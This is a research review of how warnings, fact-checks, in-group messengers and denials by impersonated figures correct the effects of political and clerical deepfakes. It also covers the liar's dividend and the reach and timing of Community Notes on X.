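As fake videos lose their defects, viewers have less to check a warning against, so more depends on whether they believe its source. But that source may not need to be from the viewer's own group. In the experiments with written claims, readers also had nothing to inspect, and a neutral corrector usually did about as well as one from their own side.

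A messenger also needs to know that the video is fake, and that is getting harder. In the study of crisis videos, AI models trained to spot generated footage caught 70.5% of videos made from a written description, 42.7% of those made from a given first frame, and 28.3% of those made from given first and last frames. *Is this real?*, which compared people with a machine-learning detector, found that people did better than the detector on deepfake videos but worse on deepfake images.

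Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, found that viewers doubt deepfakes in which politicians contradict their known positions, a clue that doesn't depend on image quality. Barari and colleagues' detection task fits this finding. The deepfake that the most people caught (89%) showed Trump announcing his resignation before the election, and the one that the fewest caught (21%) showed Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. Party colleagues may be no better than anyone else at spotting a bad lip movement, but they know what a politician has said on a subject for years and could use that knowledge to explain why the words in the video are out of character. This would help little against a plausible fake.

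### Generic warnings and distrust of real video

A generic warning lowers belief in what a video shows without helping people recognise a fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's Experiment 2, the generic warning reduced the deepfake's influence almost as much as the specific one did, with R at about 0.42. But it didn't make viewers any more likely to think the video was a deepfake. By the same calculation, it also removed 28% of the genuine confession video's influence on belief in Carter's guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend avoiding generic warnings.

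Other experiments had similar results. Lewis and colleagues describe one by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, in which a general message about deepfakes increased disbelief in the videos that followed, real or fake. In Lewis and colleagues' own experiment, 45% of the people who knew that at least one clip was a deepfake picked more than one, so they must have labelled at least one genuine video as fake. A large British experiment, described by co-author Chadwick in *Deepfakes and disinformation*, found that deepfakes were more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them, and that the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

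A specific warning does less of this damage, but only if it is correct. When Clark and Lewandowsky attached theirs to the genuine confession, it removed 36% of the video's influence, which helps explain why the liar's dividend worries researchers. Even a correct warning can affect more than the video it is about. Spearing and colleagues found that warned viewers also trusted the spoken introduction less. If this extends to other material shown alongside a fake, someone who posts a correction next to the flagged video could lose some credibility too. Posting it separately might avoid this, but nobody seems to have tested it.

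Labels can also mislead in the other direction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims that came with them, but also made people more sceptical of the true ones. Participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. People seem to take a label about how an image was made as a judgment of whether the claim is true. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, and this confusion could make such labels less useful than legislators expect.

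### From warnings to corrections

All the warnings in these experiments came before the video. A trusted messenger usually speaks after people have watched a fake, and perhaps after they have argued about it with friends, so a correction might leave more of the fake's influence than the 37% that remained in the bribe experiment. But in the experiment with misleading articles attributed to AI, the correction afterwards worked and the message beforehand did not. The earlier message, however, was about AI in general and not about the article.

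The experiments also tested the warnings under ideal conditions. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds, while labels on social media are easy to miss. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded people who couldn't say where Carter's money was hidden, so their results apply to viewers who had listened to the end.

Participants also answered immediately. Ching and colleagues raise the possibility of a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message longer than the reason to discount it. If that happens with deepfakes, a warning could work well on the day and poorly a month later. None of the 22 studies in their review tested for this.

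Real politicians are a harder test than fictional characters such as Carter and Whittaker, and Barari and colleagues found that information about deepfakes reduced the effects of their fakes only sometimes, and then only somewhat. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent study of fake videos of politicians, in which fact-checks did not undo all the harm to the targets' reputations.

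## What a fact-check repairs after a fake video has been seen

Two large experiments tested fact-checks on people who had watched a fake video of a politician, with different results for the politician's reputation. Both used neutral, journalist-style fact-checks that made no appeal to the viewer's party or faith, so the results are evidence about correcting deepfakes but not about in-group messengers.

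### Reputations after a fact-check

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake stories about an innocent politician on 2,085 people. The stories suggested a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice and appeared as text, cheapfakes or deepfakes. Both kinds of video substantially damaged people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and their voting intentions, and the deepfakes were no worse than the cheapfakes. The text did no substantial damage. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage from the videos and sometimes eliminated it. Because Dan used several scandals, the result is less likely to depend on one unusually good or bad clip.

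The finding about text seems to conflict with the Elizabeth Warren experiment, where text deceived as many people as video. But in the early draft of that study, the video appeared to hurt her rating more than the text did. Video may change people's feelings about a politician more than it changes whether they believe the story. Dan's result also leaves open whether fact-checks work better on text than on video, because the text did almost no damage for a fact-check to repair.

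Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber got a less encouraging result in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to Petrova, they questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times in 2021, with the second round two days after the first and the third three days after that. Some participants watched a genuine political address and others watched a fake. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appearing to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration.

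Viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought less of Pelosi and Buma afterwards. Some participants read a fact-check immediately after the video. It made them even less likely to believe the footage, but it didn't restore the politicians' reputations.

| | Dan | Pelosi and Buma videos |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,085 | More than 3,000, US and Netherlands |
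| What the fake suggested | Sex, corruption or prejudice scandal | Extreme views that contradicted the politician's record |
| Fact-check | Journalistic | Point-by-point refutation, straight after the video |
| Damage without a fact-check | Attitudes, emotions and voting intentions | Opinion of the politician |
| Effect of the fact-check on reputation | Reduced the damage, sometimes to nothing | Did not repair it |

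### Why the results might differ

How much a fact-check repairs may depend mainly on how many viewers believed the fake at first. A fact-check can change the minds of people who think the video is genuine, but it does little for people who already doubt it and still like the politician less after seeing it.

Suppose a fake video lowers a politician's rating by 2 points among viewers who believe it and by 0.5 points among those who don't. Suppose also that a fact-check convinces every believer that the video is fake, and that they then respond like the viewers who never believed it.

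| Share of viewers who believe the fake | Damage without a fact-check | Damage with a fact-check | Share of damage remaining (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The fact-check fully persuades viewers in both cases, and they end up with the same opinion. But it repairs 1.2 points of the damage from the convincing fake and only 0.3 points from the unconvincing one, so a researcher studying the unconvincing fake would probably conclude that fact-checks do little for reputations.

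This explanation works only if Dan's videos were more convincing than the Pelosi and Buma videos. That is plausible, since people can imagine almost any politician in a corruption scandal, whereas Pelosi siding with the rioters contradicted what most Americans knew about her. The Pelosi and Buma videos also had small visual glitches and used voice actors. Other evidence suggests that a fake can do damage without being believed. Ching and colleagues describe an experiment in which a deepfake lowered viewers' opinions of the politician it showed even though they didn't rate it as credible.

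A repair of 0.3 points would also be hard to detect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.75, as von der Leyen's integrity ratings did in the earlier example, 0.3 points is d = 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 / d² people per group, or about 540 here, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Hameleers's team divided its 3,000 participants between two countries, and then among the genuine video, the fake, and the fake with different countermeasures, so the groups were probably smaller than 540. A small repair could therefore have gone undetected, although Petrova writes that the fact-checks "completely failed" to reverse the damage.

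The content of the fact-check may matter too. The fact-checks in the Pelosi and Buma experiment refuted the statements in the videos point by point, as a newspaper would with a misleading speech. For a deepfake, the more important fact is that the politician never made the speech. A reader who learns only that an anti-immigrant claim is wrong has no reason to think better of Buma, and may think worse of him. The fact-checks did lower belief in the footage, but they might have done more for the politicians' reputations if they had focused on the speeches being fake.

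It is also unclear what people mean when they say they don't believe a political video. Hameleers and colleagues analysed written answers from 601 people who had watched one of three political deepfakes. Those who distrusted the plausible one mostly said the politician was insincere. They apparently thought the politician had said the words without meaning them, which is a good reason to think less of the politician. The implausible fakes produced a different pattern, and the Pelosi and Buma videos were implausible, so this misunderstanding probably explains only a little of the damage those videos did. Researchers should still ask viewers whether the recording is genuine, not only whether it is believable.

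The comparison group could also have made the damage look larger than it was. People in that group watched a genuine speech, which may have improved their opinion of the politician. If so, the speech caused some of the gap between the groups, and no fact-check of the fake could have closed that part.

### How long the damage lasted

By the last survey, five days after the first, the damage to Pelosi's and Buma's reputations had largely faded. A fact-check's failure to repair a reputation for a few days matters much more if the fake appears just before an election than if it appears a year earlier.

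The fading also limits conclusions about whether a fact-check's benefit lasts, because by then little of the video's effect was left to correct.

Outside an experiment, people may see the same fake many times, along with jokes and arguments about it. American participants who watched the Pelosi video twice lowered their opinion of her further, although they didn't find the video any more believable. The damage from a widely shared fake could therefore last longer than it did here.

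The fakes lowered ratings most among people who had liked the politician before. People who already disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their ratings, mostly because these were already very low. An average over all participants therefore combines supporters, whose opinion a fact-check could restore, with opponents, whose opinion had little room to fall. The fakes didn't change people's political views, and Americans who saw the Pelosi video were no more supportive of the riot.

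### Whether people remember the label

Repairing belief also depends on people later remembering that the video was fake. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 204 people, many of them students. They watched 51 short clips of Joe Biden, 27 of them deepfakes, each labelled underneath as real or fake. Later in the same session, they saw a list of the statements from the clips and had to recall how each clip had been labelled.

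Participants remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake and 84.2% of the genuine clips as real. On average, they remembered about two of the 27 fakes as real and about four of the 24 real clips as fake. Remembering a real clip as fake is less harmful to Biden if the statement is embarrassing, but it would also let people forget something he did say.

The 93.8% is probably too high for deepfakes outside the study. No group watched the clips without labels, and some of the fake statements were so outlandish that people could have identified them without remembering anything. In one fake clip, Biden said he picked Kamala Harris to get the Black vote even though he didn't like her. Participants who found the fake statements more believable were worse at telling the real and fake clips apart from memory (r = −0.37). Recall would probably also be worse after a few weeks.

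The claim in the paper's title, that labels work especially well on people who dislike the speaker, has weak support. Recall did not differ significantly between Democrats, independents and Republicans (p = 0.21) or between people with different opinions of Biden (p = 0.06). The effect of disliking Biden came from a regression with predictors selected from a long list, a method that often produces chance findings. Republicans also found the fake statements more believable on average, which should have made the labels harder for them to remember.

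Biden's rating hardly changed, going from 3.68 before the clips to 3.77 after them on a seven-point scale. That contrasts with the harm to Pelosi and Buma, but this experiment can't show that the labels protected him, because everyone saw labels and almost half the clips were genuine.

Labels can also make people less willing to engage with a video. In an experiment on deepfake news, a tag marking the video as false had this effect on people who had found the person shown particularly vivid. Lower engagement helps slow the spread of a fake, but it doesn't show that viewers stopped believing the video.

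A label that arrives after the video can still lower its credibility. In *It's nothing but a deepfake!* (2023), researchers falsely labelled a genuine political speech as misinformation or a deepfake. People found the speech less credible even when the label came late, and the effect was still present three days afterwards, but their policy preferences did not change. The late label's effect is encouraging for corrections, although here the label discredited a real recording.

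### Who delivers the correction

No published experiment appears to have varied whether the person debunking a deepfake shares the viewer's party or religion. The sources Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing are all institutions or strangers, though some viewers will already follow one of them, the video's creator.

The closest experiment, by Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, compared AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes on synthetic media among 1,018 people in the Netherlands. These labels differ in content as well as source. An AI label describes how someone made an image, while a fact-check label states whether its message is true. Any difference in their effects might therefore not come from the messenger.

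*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) isolates the effect of the source better, but it tests false posts on Facebook and Twitter instead of deepfakes. Participants saw the posts without labels or with warnings from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four warnings lowered trust in the false posts. The AI tool's warning had the largest effect, by a modest margin, followed by those from fact-checkers, other users and the platform.

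The ranking of sources depended on whether people trusted the media. Among those who distrusted news organisations, the AI tool worked significantly better than every other source, and warnings from the platform, other users and fact-checkers had less effect than among people who trusted the media. Those who trusted the media responded about equally to all four. This fits the experiment in which AI labels worked best on Republicans. It also suggests that the source of a correction matters most to people who have rejected the usual sources, and that an alternative source doesn't have to belong to their group.

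Warnings from other users did not significantly change whether people intended to share the false posts, although the other three warnings did. Other users were the closest to peers in the experiment, but they were strangers.

Other researchers have varied the corrector's politics but used written falsehoods, as Lee and colleagues did when they tested partisan fact-checkers. Spearing and colleagues used a deepfake, but they varied the witness in it instead of the corrector.

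*Fighting fake news with fake faces* (Lu) tested deepfakes as corrections. In this online experiment, 1,346 participants saw either a control condition or a deepfake in which the source of a false claim appeared to retract it, in a serious, humorous or satirical style. All three versions reduced false beliefs, but support for the related policies did not change. Among people who supported the source, the purely humorous version worked better than the satirical one.

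For those supporters, the apparent corrector was about as in-group as a messenger can be, and was also speaking against their own interest. But nobody else delivered the same correction in the experiment, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the speaker. A real campaign could hardly use this method, because people would have good reason to ignore the retraction once they learned it was itself a deepfake, and the campaign would have attributed invented words to a real person.

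In *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of the British public, 54.4% of people said they would trust fact-checking organisations on deepfakes, 46.3% scientific experts and 36.9% AI-based technologies. A few people named the police, the security service MI5 or their friends, but these seem to have been write-in answers, so the low numbers don't show that people distrust their friends on the subject. Still, the most popular choices were all sources that could plausibly examine a video.

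### What a trusted messenger could add

An in-group messenger could help correct both the belief that a clip is authentic and the belief that the event happened, mainly by making the evidence easier to accept. The messenger can add little when the fake is implausible, because most viewers already doubt the clip and a neutral fact-check lowers belief further. The messenger can help more when the fake is plausible, particularly among people who distrust fact-checkers. As the Bayes' theorem example showed, a political rival's denial helps the person shown in a plausible fake more than a colleague's does.

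Neutral fact-checks have their most obvious gap in repairing reputation, and a trusted in-group voice may do that better. The people whose opinion of Pelosi fell most were those who had liked her. They already had grounds to doubt the video, so another reason to call it fake might not have helped. A fellow Democrat could have told them that she had never held such views, that the party still stood behind her, and that they had no reason to feel differently about her. Messages like these could help even people who already doubt the video, by replacing the bad feeling it caused. This is a guess, and the damage faded within a week, which suggests that many people would recover without the help.

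A test would have to separate this effect from that of ordinary campaigning. If a popular Democrat praises Pelosi and her ratings rise, the praise might have raised them just as much without the deepfake. Some participants who never saw the fake would therefore need to hear the same praise. If their opinion of her rose as much as that of participants who had seen the fake, the praise would have given her a general boost without specifically repairing the damage the fake had done.

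Such an experiment would also need about 580 people per group to detect the 0.3-point gain from shared party in the mayor example, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Five groups (no video, the video alone, and the video followed by an own-party, other-party or neutral correction) would need about 2,900 people, and the group that hears only the praise would add about 580 more.

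## When the person in the video says it is fake

For many viewers, the most trusted in-group voice on a deepfake is the person it shows. Father Mike Schmitz, a Catholic priest and podcaster in Minnesota, has more than 1.2 million YouTube subscribers, and he is probably the best person to tell them that a Schmitz sermon is fake. He doesn't need a forensic analyst to do this, because he knows what he has preached.

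No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of an honest denial by the person in a deepfake. The evidence consists of anecdotal press reports about real cases, which don't measure belief, and experiments on the reverse situation, in which politicians falsely call genuine recordings fake.

### Zelensky and the surrender video

On 16 March 2022, hackers broke into a broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24 and made its news ticker show messages that seemed to come from President Zelensky. The messages told Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that he had fled Kyiv, according to *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation. Zelensky filmed a short reply and called the messages a childish provocation. The same day, a deepfake of him saying similar things spread on Telegram and the Russian social network VKontakte. He answered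 on Instagram, "We are at home and defending Ukraine" (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022, *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*).

Ukrainians mocked the poor picture and sound of the fake Zelensky video, and it doesn't seem to have convinced many of them. That is weak evidence that his denial worked, because the video was so crude that most people might have rejected it anyway. Some commenters in Russia suggested that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind.

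Even a soldier who believed that theory would have known not to surrender. An order has force only while the president stands by it, so Zelensky's reply cancelled any order to surrender, even for people who thought the video was genuine. A denial can't do as much for the mayor in a fake confession, because it can't change whether the mayor took the bribe.

### Impersonated clergy

Many fakes of clergy, like the surrender video, use a person's authority to ask for something. In one fake, "Schmitz" urged viewers to click a link and secure a blessing before it was too late. In November 2025 the real Schmitz published *Addressing the FAKE Videos of Me*, a warning that included examples of the fakes. Followers who hear him say that he isn't selling blessings have no reason to buy one, even if they never examine the video. In Egypt, the media centre of Al-Azhar, a leading institution of Sunni Islam,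 warned that fake videos and advertisements showed its Grand Imam, Ahmed El-Tayeb, promoting unverified medical products. The OECD's database of AI incidents lists the case as *AI-Generated Deepfakes Impersonate Al-Azhar Grand Imam for Fraudulent Medical Ads*.

Other fakes misrepresent what a person has done. Bishop Robert Barron, also in Minnesota, said in an August 2025 warning that a woman had told him how bad she felt about his supposed altercation in a Chicago restaurant. He told her he hadn't been in a Chicago restaurant for about five years. This is the clearest case in these reports of a follower who believed a fake and then heard the person it showed deny it, but National Catholic Register's *Bishop Barron Warns About Fake AI Videos Impersonating Him* doesn't mention whether she was convinced.

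The other anecdotes are even weaker evidence of whether people stopped believing. WIRED's *AI Deepfakes Are Impersonating Pastors to Try to Scam Their Congregations* (2026) reports that some of the top comments under Schmitz's warning came from followers who had seen fakes of other Catholic figures. People who comment on a warning were probably already suspicious. OSV News' *Deepfake Popes and Bishops Abound* (2026) reports that Father Rafael Capó, a university dean in Miami, learned about his impersonators when followers wrote to ask, "Father, is this you?" So some people do check with the person they trust, at least when a message asks for money, but nobody counted the followers who didn't ask.

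The Vatican's communications department has reported hundreds of accounts that post fake videos of Pope Leo XIV, and it says in Catholic World Report's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’ images of Pope Leo XIV* that new ones appear as quickly as platforms remove the old ones. Denying each video would be hopeless, so the Vatican and the priests mostly give general warnings. But in experiments, general warnings also made people doubt genuine videos.

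Barron tried to avoid this by asking people to look for his own channels and for the blue check mark next to his name. The advice works well against fake sermons because a bishop's real sermons appear on his channels. But a secret recording of a bishop misbehaving would never appear there, so a follower who applied the rule strictly would reject it even if it were genuine.

Some fakes show invented people, so no real person can deny them. One widely copied video shows a bishop driving immigration agents away from a church, and thousands of comments suggest that many viewers thought it was real. Another, with over 11 million views, shows a pastor shouting about billionaires. Corrections have to come from someone else, such as the diocese or church the speaker supposedly belongs to.

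### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling a genuine recording fake. The main test of the idea is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, conducted between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read about it, and in two of the experiments others watched the video.

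Participants in four of the experiments then saw either no response from the politician or one of two invented replies claiming that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. In one reply, the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. In the other, the politician rallied supporters by blaming opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows the gains in support compared with no response, in standard deviations, from the two experiments that used both text and video.

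| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about all information | +0.19 | +0.24 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Rallying against opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | Not significant | +0.14 |

Across all the text experiments, the average gain was 0.17 for casting doubt and 0.21 for rallying. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician. A false claim of misinformation reduced this to between 32% and 34%.

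Lying politicians gained support even from the other party. The rallying reply raised their support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from their own party and by 0.17, about 60% as much, among people from the other party, even though the reply attacked that side. The political value of these gains differed because opponents moved from strong to milder rejection, whereas supporters moved from neutral to favourable.

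The replies raised support more consistently than they lowered belief in the scandal. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply thought the politician had really said the words, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw one. The earlier experiments asked vaguer questions and found no significant difference in belief between replying and staying silent. Schiff and colleagues suggest that calling a story fake could also make a politician look willing to stand up to the media, which would help even among voters who think the story is true.

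Calling a scandal misinformation may not win much more support than simply denying it. In a separate experiment on scandals described in text, the misinformation claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. A plain denial produced 0.05 more than an apology, which was not significant, and the misinformation claim and the plain denial did not differ significantly from each other. R can't be calculated for any of these replies, because every participant had learned about the scandal and the experiment didn't measure support without it.

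The weaker result for video could be good news, since a politician caught on camera would struggle to escape by calling the footage fake. But Schiff and colleagues point out that if video is so believable, politicians who truthfully deny a deepfake may get no "truth-teller's dividend" either.

The difference between text and video may have other causes. A politician answering a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than saying a written story was false. The one success against video came in 2022, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in 2021. It also came just after an election, when people may have been readier to rally. In *Brief 85*, a summary of the research for practitioners, Williamson cautions that the experiments predate the spread of convincing deepfake tools.

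### Discrediting genuine video

A later German experiment found a large effect for video. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people, most of them students, a genuine clip of either Dade Phelan, a Texas Republican, or Robin Comey, a Connecticut Democrat, slurring a speech. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised.

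| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Phelan, "deepfake" | Phelan, apology | Comey, "deepfake" | Comey, apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to lead | 4.39 | 2.97 | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video is technically manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the gap that Schiff and colleagues found between a claim of misinformation and an apology. Much of it may be a penalty for apologising. Slurred speech could come from tiredness or illness, but an apology rules out these innocent explanations. The study had no group who saw no response, so the researchers couldn't separate the benefit of lying from the penalty for apologising. They estimated that only about a sixth of the effect (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from people thinking the video was fake.

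The second row of the table may matter more. A rating of 4 meant "undecided", so people who had just read an apology from Phelan were still, on average, unsure whether the clip was genuine. The participants could not vote in Texas or Connecticut and had little reason to care about either politician. Grohmann and colleagues therefore showed that a stranger's lie can make people doubt a real video, but not how much more readily a loyal supporter would accept the lie.

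A hostile outsider can also discredit a genuine video. In *It's nothing but a deepfake!*, 788 Dutch participants watched a speech on the EU's climate plans by Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official. Invented fact-checks falsely claimed either that the video contained inaccurate statements or that the climate lobby had used AI to fabricate his words. Participants found the deepfake claim less credible than the claim of inaccuracy, but it damaged the video's credibility just as much.

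The damage was greatest among people who thought climate change was urgent, and so were likely to agree with Timmermans. The researchers suggest that these people cared more about accuracy and were more open to a correction. A simpler explanation is that people who already doubted him had less trust to lose. On either account, liking a speaker's message didn't protect a genuine recording from someone who imitated a fact-checker. (This reaction was measured straight after the video, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant three days later.)

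In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a leaked recording of one of his conversations, which investigators found to be authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and found that 91% rejected his story and 2% accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI couldn't have produced the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, an argument that gets weaker as voice generators improve. Others said they had never trusted him. The most-liked replies to an unpopular politician don't represent public opinion, but they suggest that people can benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend") only if they already have some credibility.

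The other case concerns Hemedti, who leads the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that any footage of him was AI-generated. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of him. About 53% thought it was real, and 47% distrusted it or weren't sure. Many of them presumably wanted him dead, whereas a denial would normally aim to convince his followers. But appearing on camera was the obvious way for him to show he was alive, and another video can't convince viewers who think every video of him is fake. Zelensky also replied by video, which would have had the same problem if Ukrainians had been less willing to believe him.

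### Evidence that sets an honest denial apart

Viewers can't tell whether a denial is honest from how much they trust the person making it. Suppose a supporter is 70% sure that a damaging video of their party's leader is genuine. They think the leader would call a fake video fake 80% of the time and a genuine one fake 20% of the time. When the leader denies it, the supporter's belief that the video is genuine should fall to about 37%, whether the video is a deepfake or the leader is lying. Greater trust would push it lower in both cases.

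Outside evidence can separate the two cases. Suppose journalists search for the original footage behind the video. If the video is fake, they find the original 60% of the time. If it is genuine, they wrongly announce a match 1% of the time. If they announce a match, the supporter's belief that the video is genuine should drop from 37% to about 1%. If they report finding nothing, it should rise to about 59%.

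The German broadcaster DW has done this kind of search for fakes of Pope Leo. One 36-minute video showed him praising Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Journalists searched for matching images and traced the pictures to an audience with the press on 12 May 2025, as DW's *Fact check* (2025) explains. Someone had altered the pope's lips to fit an AI-generated voice. In another fake he condemned Donald Trump, but in the original he speaks Italian and doesn't mention Trump. A viewer can watch that original without trusting DW or the Vatican. The original also shows how the fake was made, which gives people an alternative to the false account.

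This method works only when the fake is based on existing footage. A clip generated entirely from a written description has no original, and neither does a cloned voice, so a person falsely implicated by fake audio has to find other evidence.

One option is to give details that others can check. Barron's answer about Chicago was specific enough to check against a diary or with a colleague, while the reply that nobody can know what is true any more gives others nothing to check. A liar can invent details too, but risks exposure, so a denial full of checkable facts should count for more than a vague one. An in-group messenger such as a party colleague could help by vouching for those facts from their own knowledge.

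Another option is provenance data, a record attached to a file of where it came from and how people have edited it, usually with a digital signature that no longer matches if someone changes the contents. It could help Zelensky or Hemedti show that a new video is genuine. It does much less for someone incriminated by an unsigned clip, because most genuine phone recordings have no such record either. A missing signature would mean little unless nearly all recordings were signed. Mohamed notes that the technology still has security flaws and gaps in adoption, and doesn't consider it a realistic short-term answer in Sudan.

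Evidence can also remove the liar's dividend, the support a politician gains by falsely calling a true story misinformation. In one of Schiff and colleagues' experiments, that gain disappeared among participants who read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. However, the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check.

### Fake retractions

A deepfake can also show someone taking back a false claim. In Lu's experiment, such retractions reduced false beliefs. The deepfakes showed Donald Trump taking back false statements about wind energy, according to Scherer in *Lessons learned*, a column from Harvard's school of public health. The control group watched a genuine video of him talking about government spending.

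Nearly 80% of participants recognised that the video they saw was fake, so most can't have thought that Trump had changed his mind. The facts in the retraction may have persuaded them, in which case a narrator could have persuaded them just as well. Or the scene may have influenced them even though they knew it was invented, as the bribe confession influenced people who accepted that it was a deepfake.

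Scherer asks whether it is ethical to spread the truth with a deceptive technology. A clear label would answer part of that objection, and these results suggest that it might not make the video much less persuasive. But the label could be lost as people shared the clip, and Trump would then have an honest reason to call it a deepfake. His supporters would also have a reason to dismiss a genuine retraction if he ever made one.

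## How many viewers of a fake ever see the correction

Outside experiments, many people who see a fake never see the correction, which limits what any messenger can achieve. Most evidence on how many viewers see corrections comes from social media posts of every kind, written and visual, and only a little covers AI-generated video separately.

### Why corrections start behind

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, describe a later analysis of the same data, which found that false stories reached more people but otherwise spread in much the same pattern as true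 stories of the same size.

That comparison is between true and false stories in general, not between a falsehood and its own correction. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018) came closer by combining survey answers with records of the websites people visited during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Fact-checks almost never reached the people who had read false articles.

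Individual records like these are necessary because view counts alone can't show reach. If a deepfake has a million viewers and the article debunking it has 200,000 readers, reach could be anywhere from 0 to 20%, depending on how many of the readers had seen the fake. No published study appears to have measured this overlap for a deepfake. Full Fact's *Fake AI videos depict large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets* reported hundreds of negative comments from people who apparently believed the videos were real, but the comments don't show how many viewers later read the fact-check.

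### How often a note appears, and how late

Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) launched in 2021, provides the best public data on how often a correction appears next to a falsehood. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. A note is almost the opposite of an in-group correction, because it needs approval from both sides and its writer is anonymous, so readers can't tell whether it comes from their own side.

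Most notes proposed on X's Community Notes are never shown publicly. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined the 1.6 million notes from the system's first four years. Only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever showed one, and those notes appeared after an average delay of 26 hours. Some of the other posts didn't need a note, because contributors also write notes about satire and notes arguing that a post is fine as it is.

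Many notes go unpublished because they get too few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the main score for helpfulness. About a third would have passed that test too if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that third got no ratings after their first day.

Raters on one side can also block a note on contested politics by withholding the agreement it needs to be shown. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election.

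Notes seem to do somewhat better on AI-generated video. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed about 86,000 posts with videos that had received a proposed note by January 2026. Raters reached a verdict, helpful or not, on 36% of the posts with AI-generated videos, compared with about 30% of those with edited or miscaptioned ones. Raters can probably agree more easily that a clip is synthetic than that a political claim is misleading. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible defects help. If so, the advantage could shrink as generators improve.

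AI-generated videos were also up longer before anyone proposed a note, a median of 11.3 hours compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos. They were 25% more common among the most viral posts than among noted videos overall.

Delays of this length matter because posts get most of their shares early. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found that posts which eventually showed a note took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the first helpful note arrived a median of 15.3 hours after the post. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes came very late. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) also concluded that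 notes came too late to reduce engagement in the early stage, when posts spread fastest.

AI has since increased the number of notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that the number of notes shown each day has risen 86% since September 2025, when X first let AI systems propose them. One AI writer built by X wrote 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. People still decide which notes appear, and a note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be shown.

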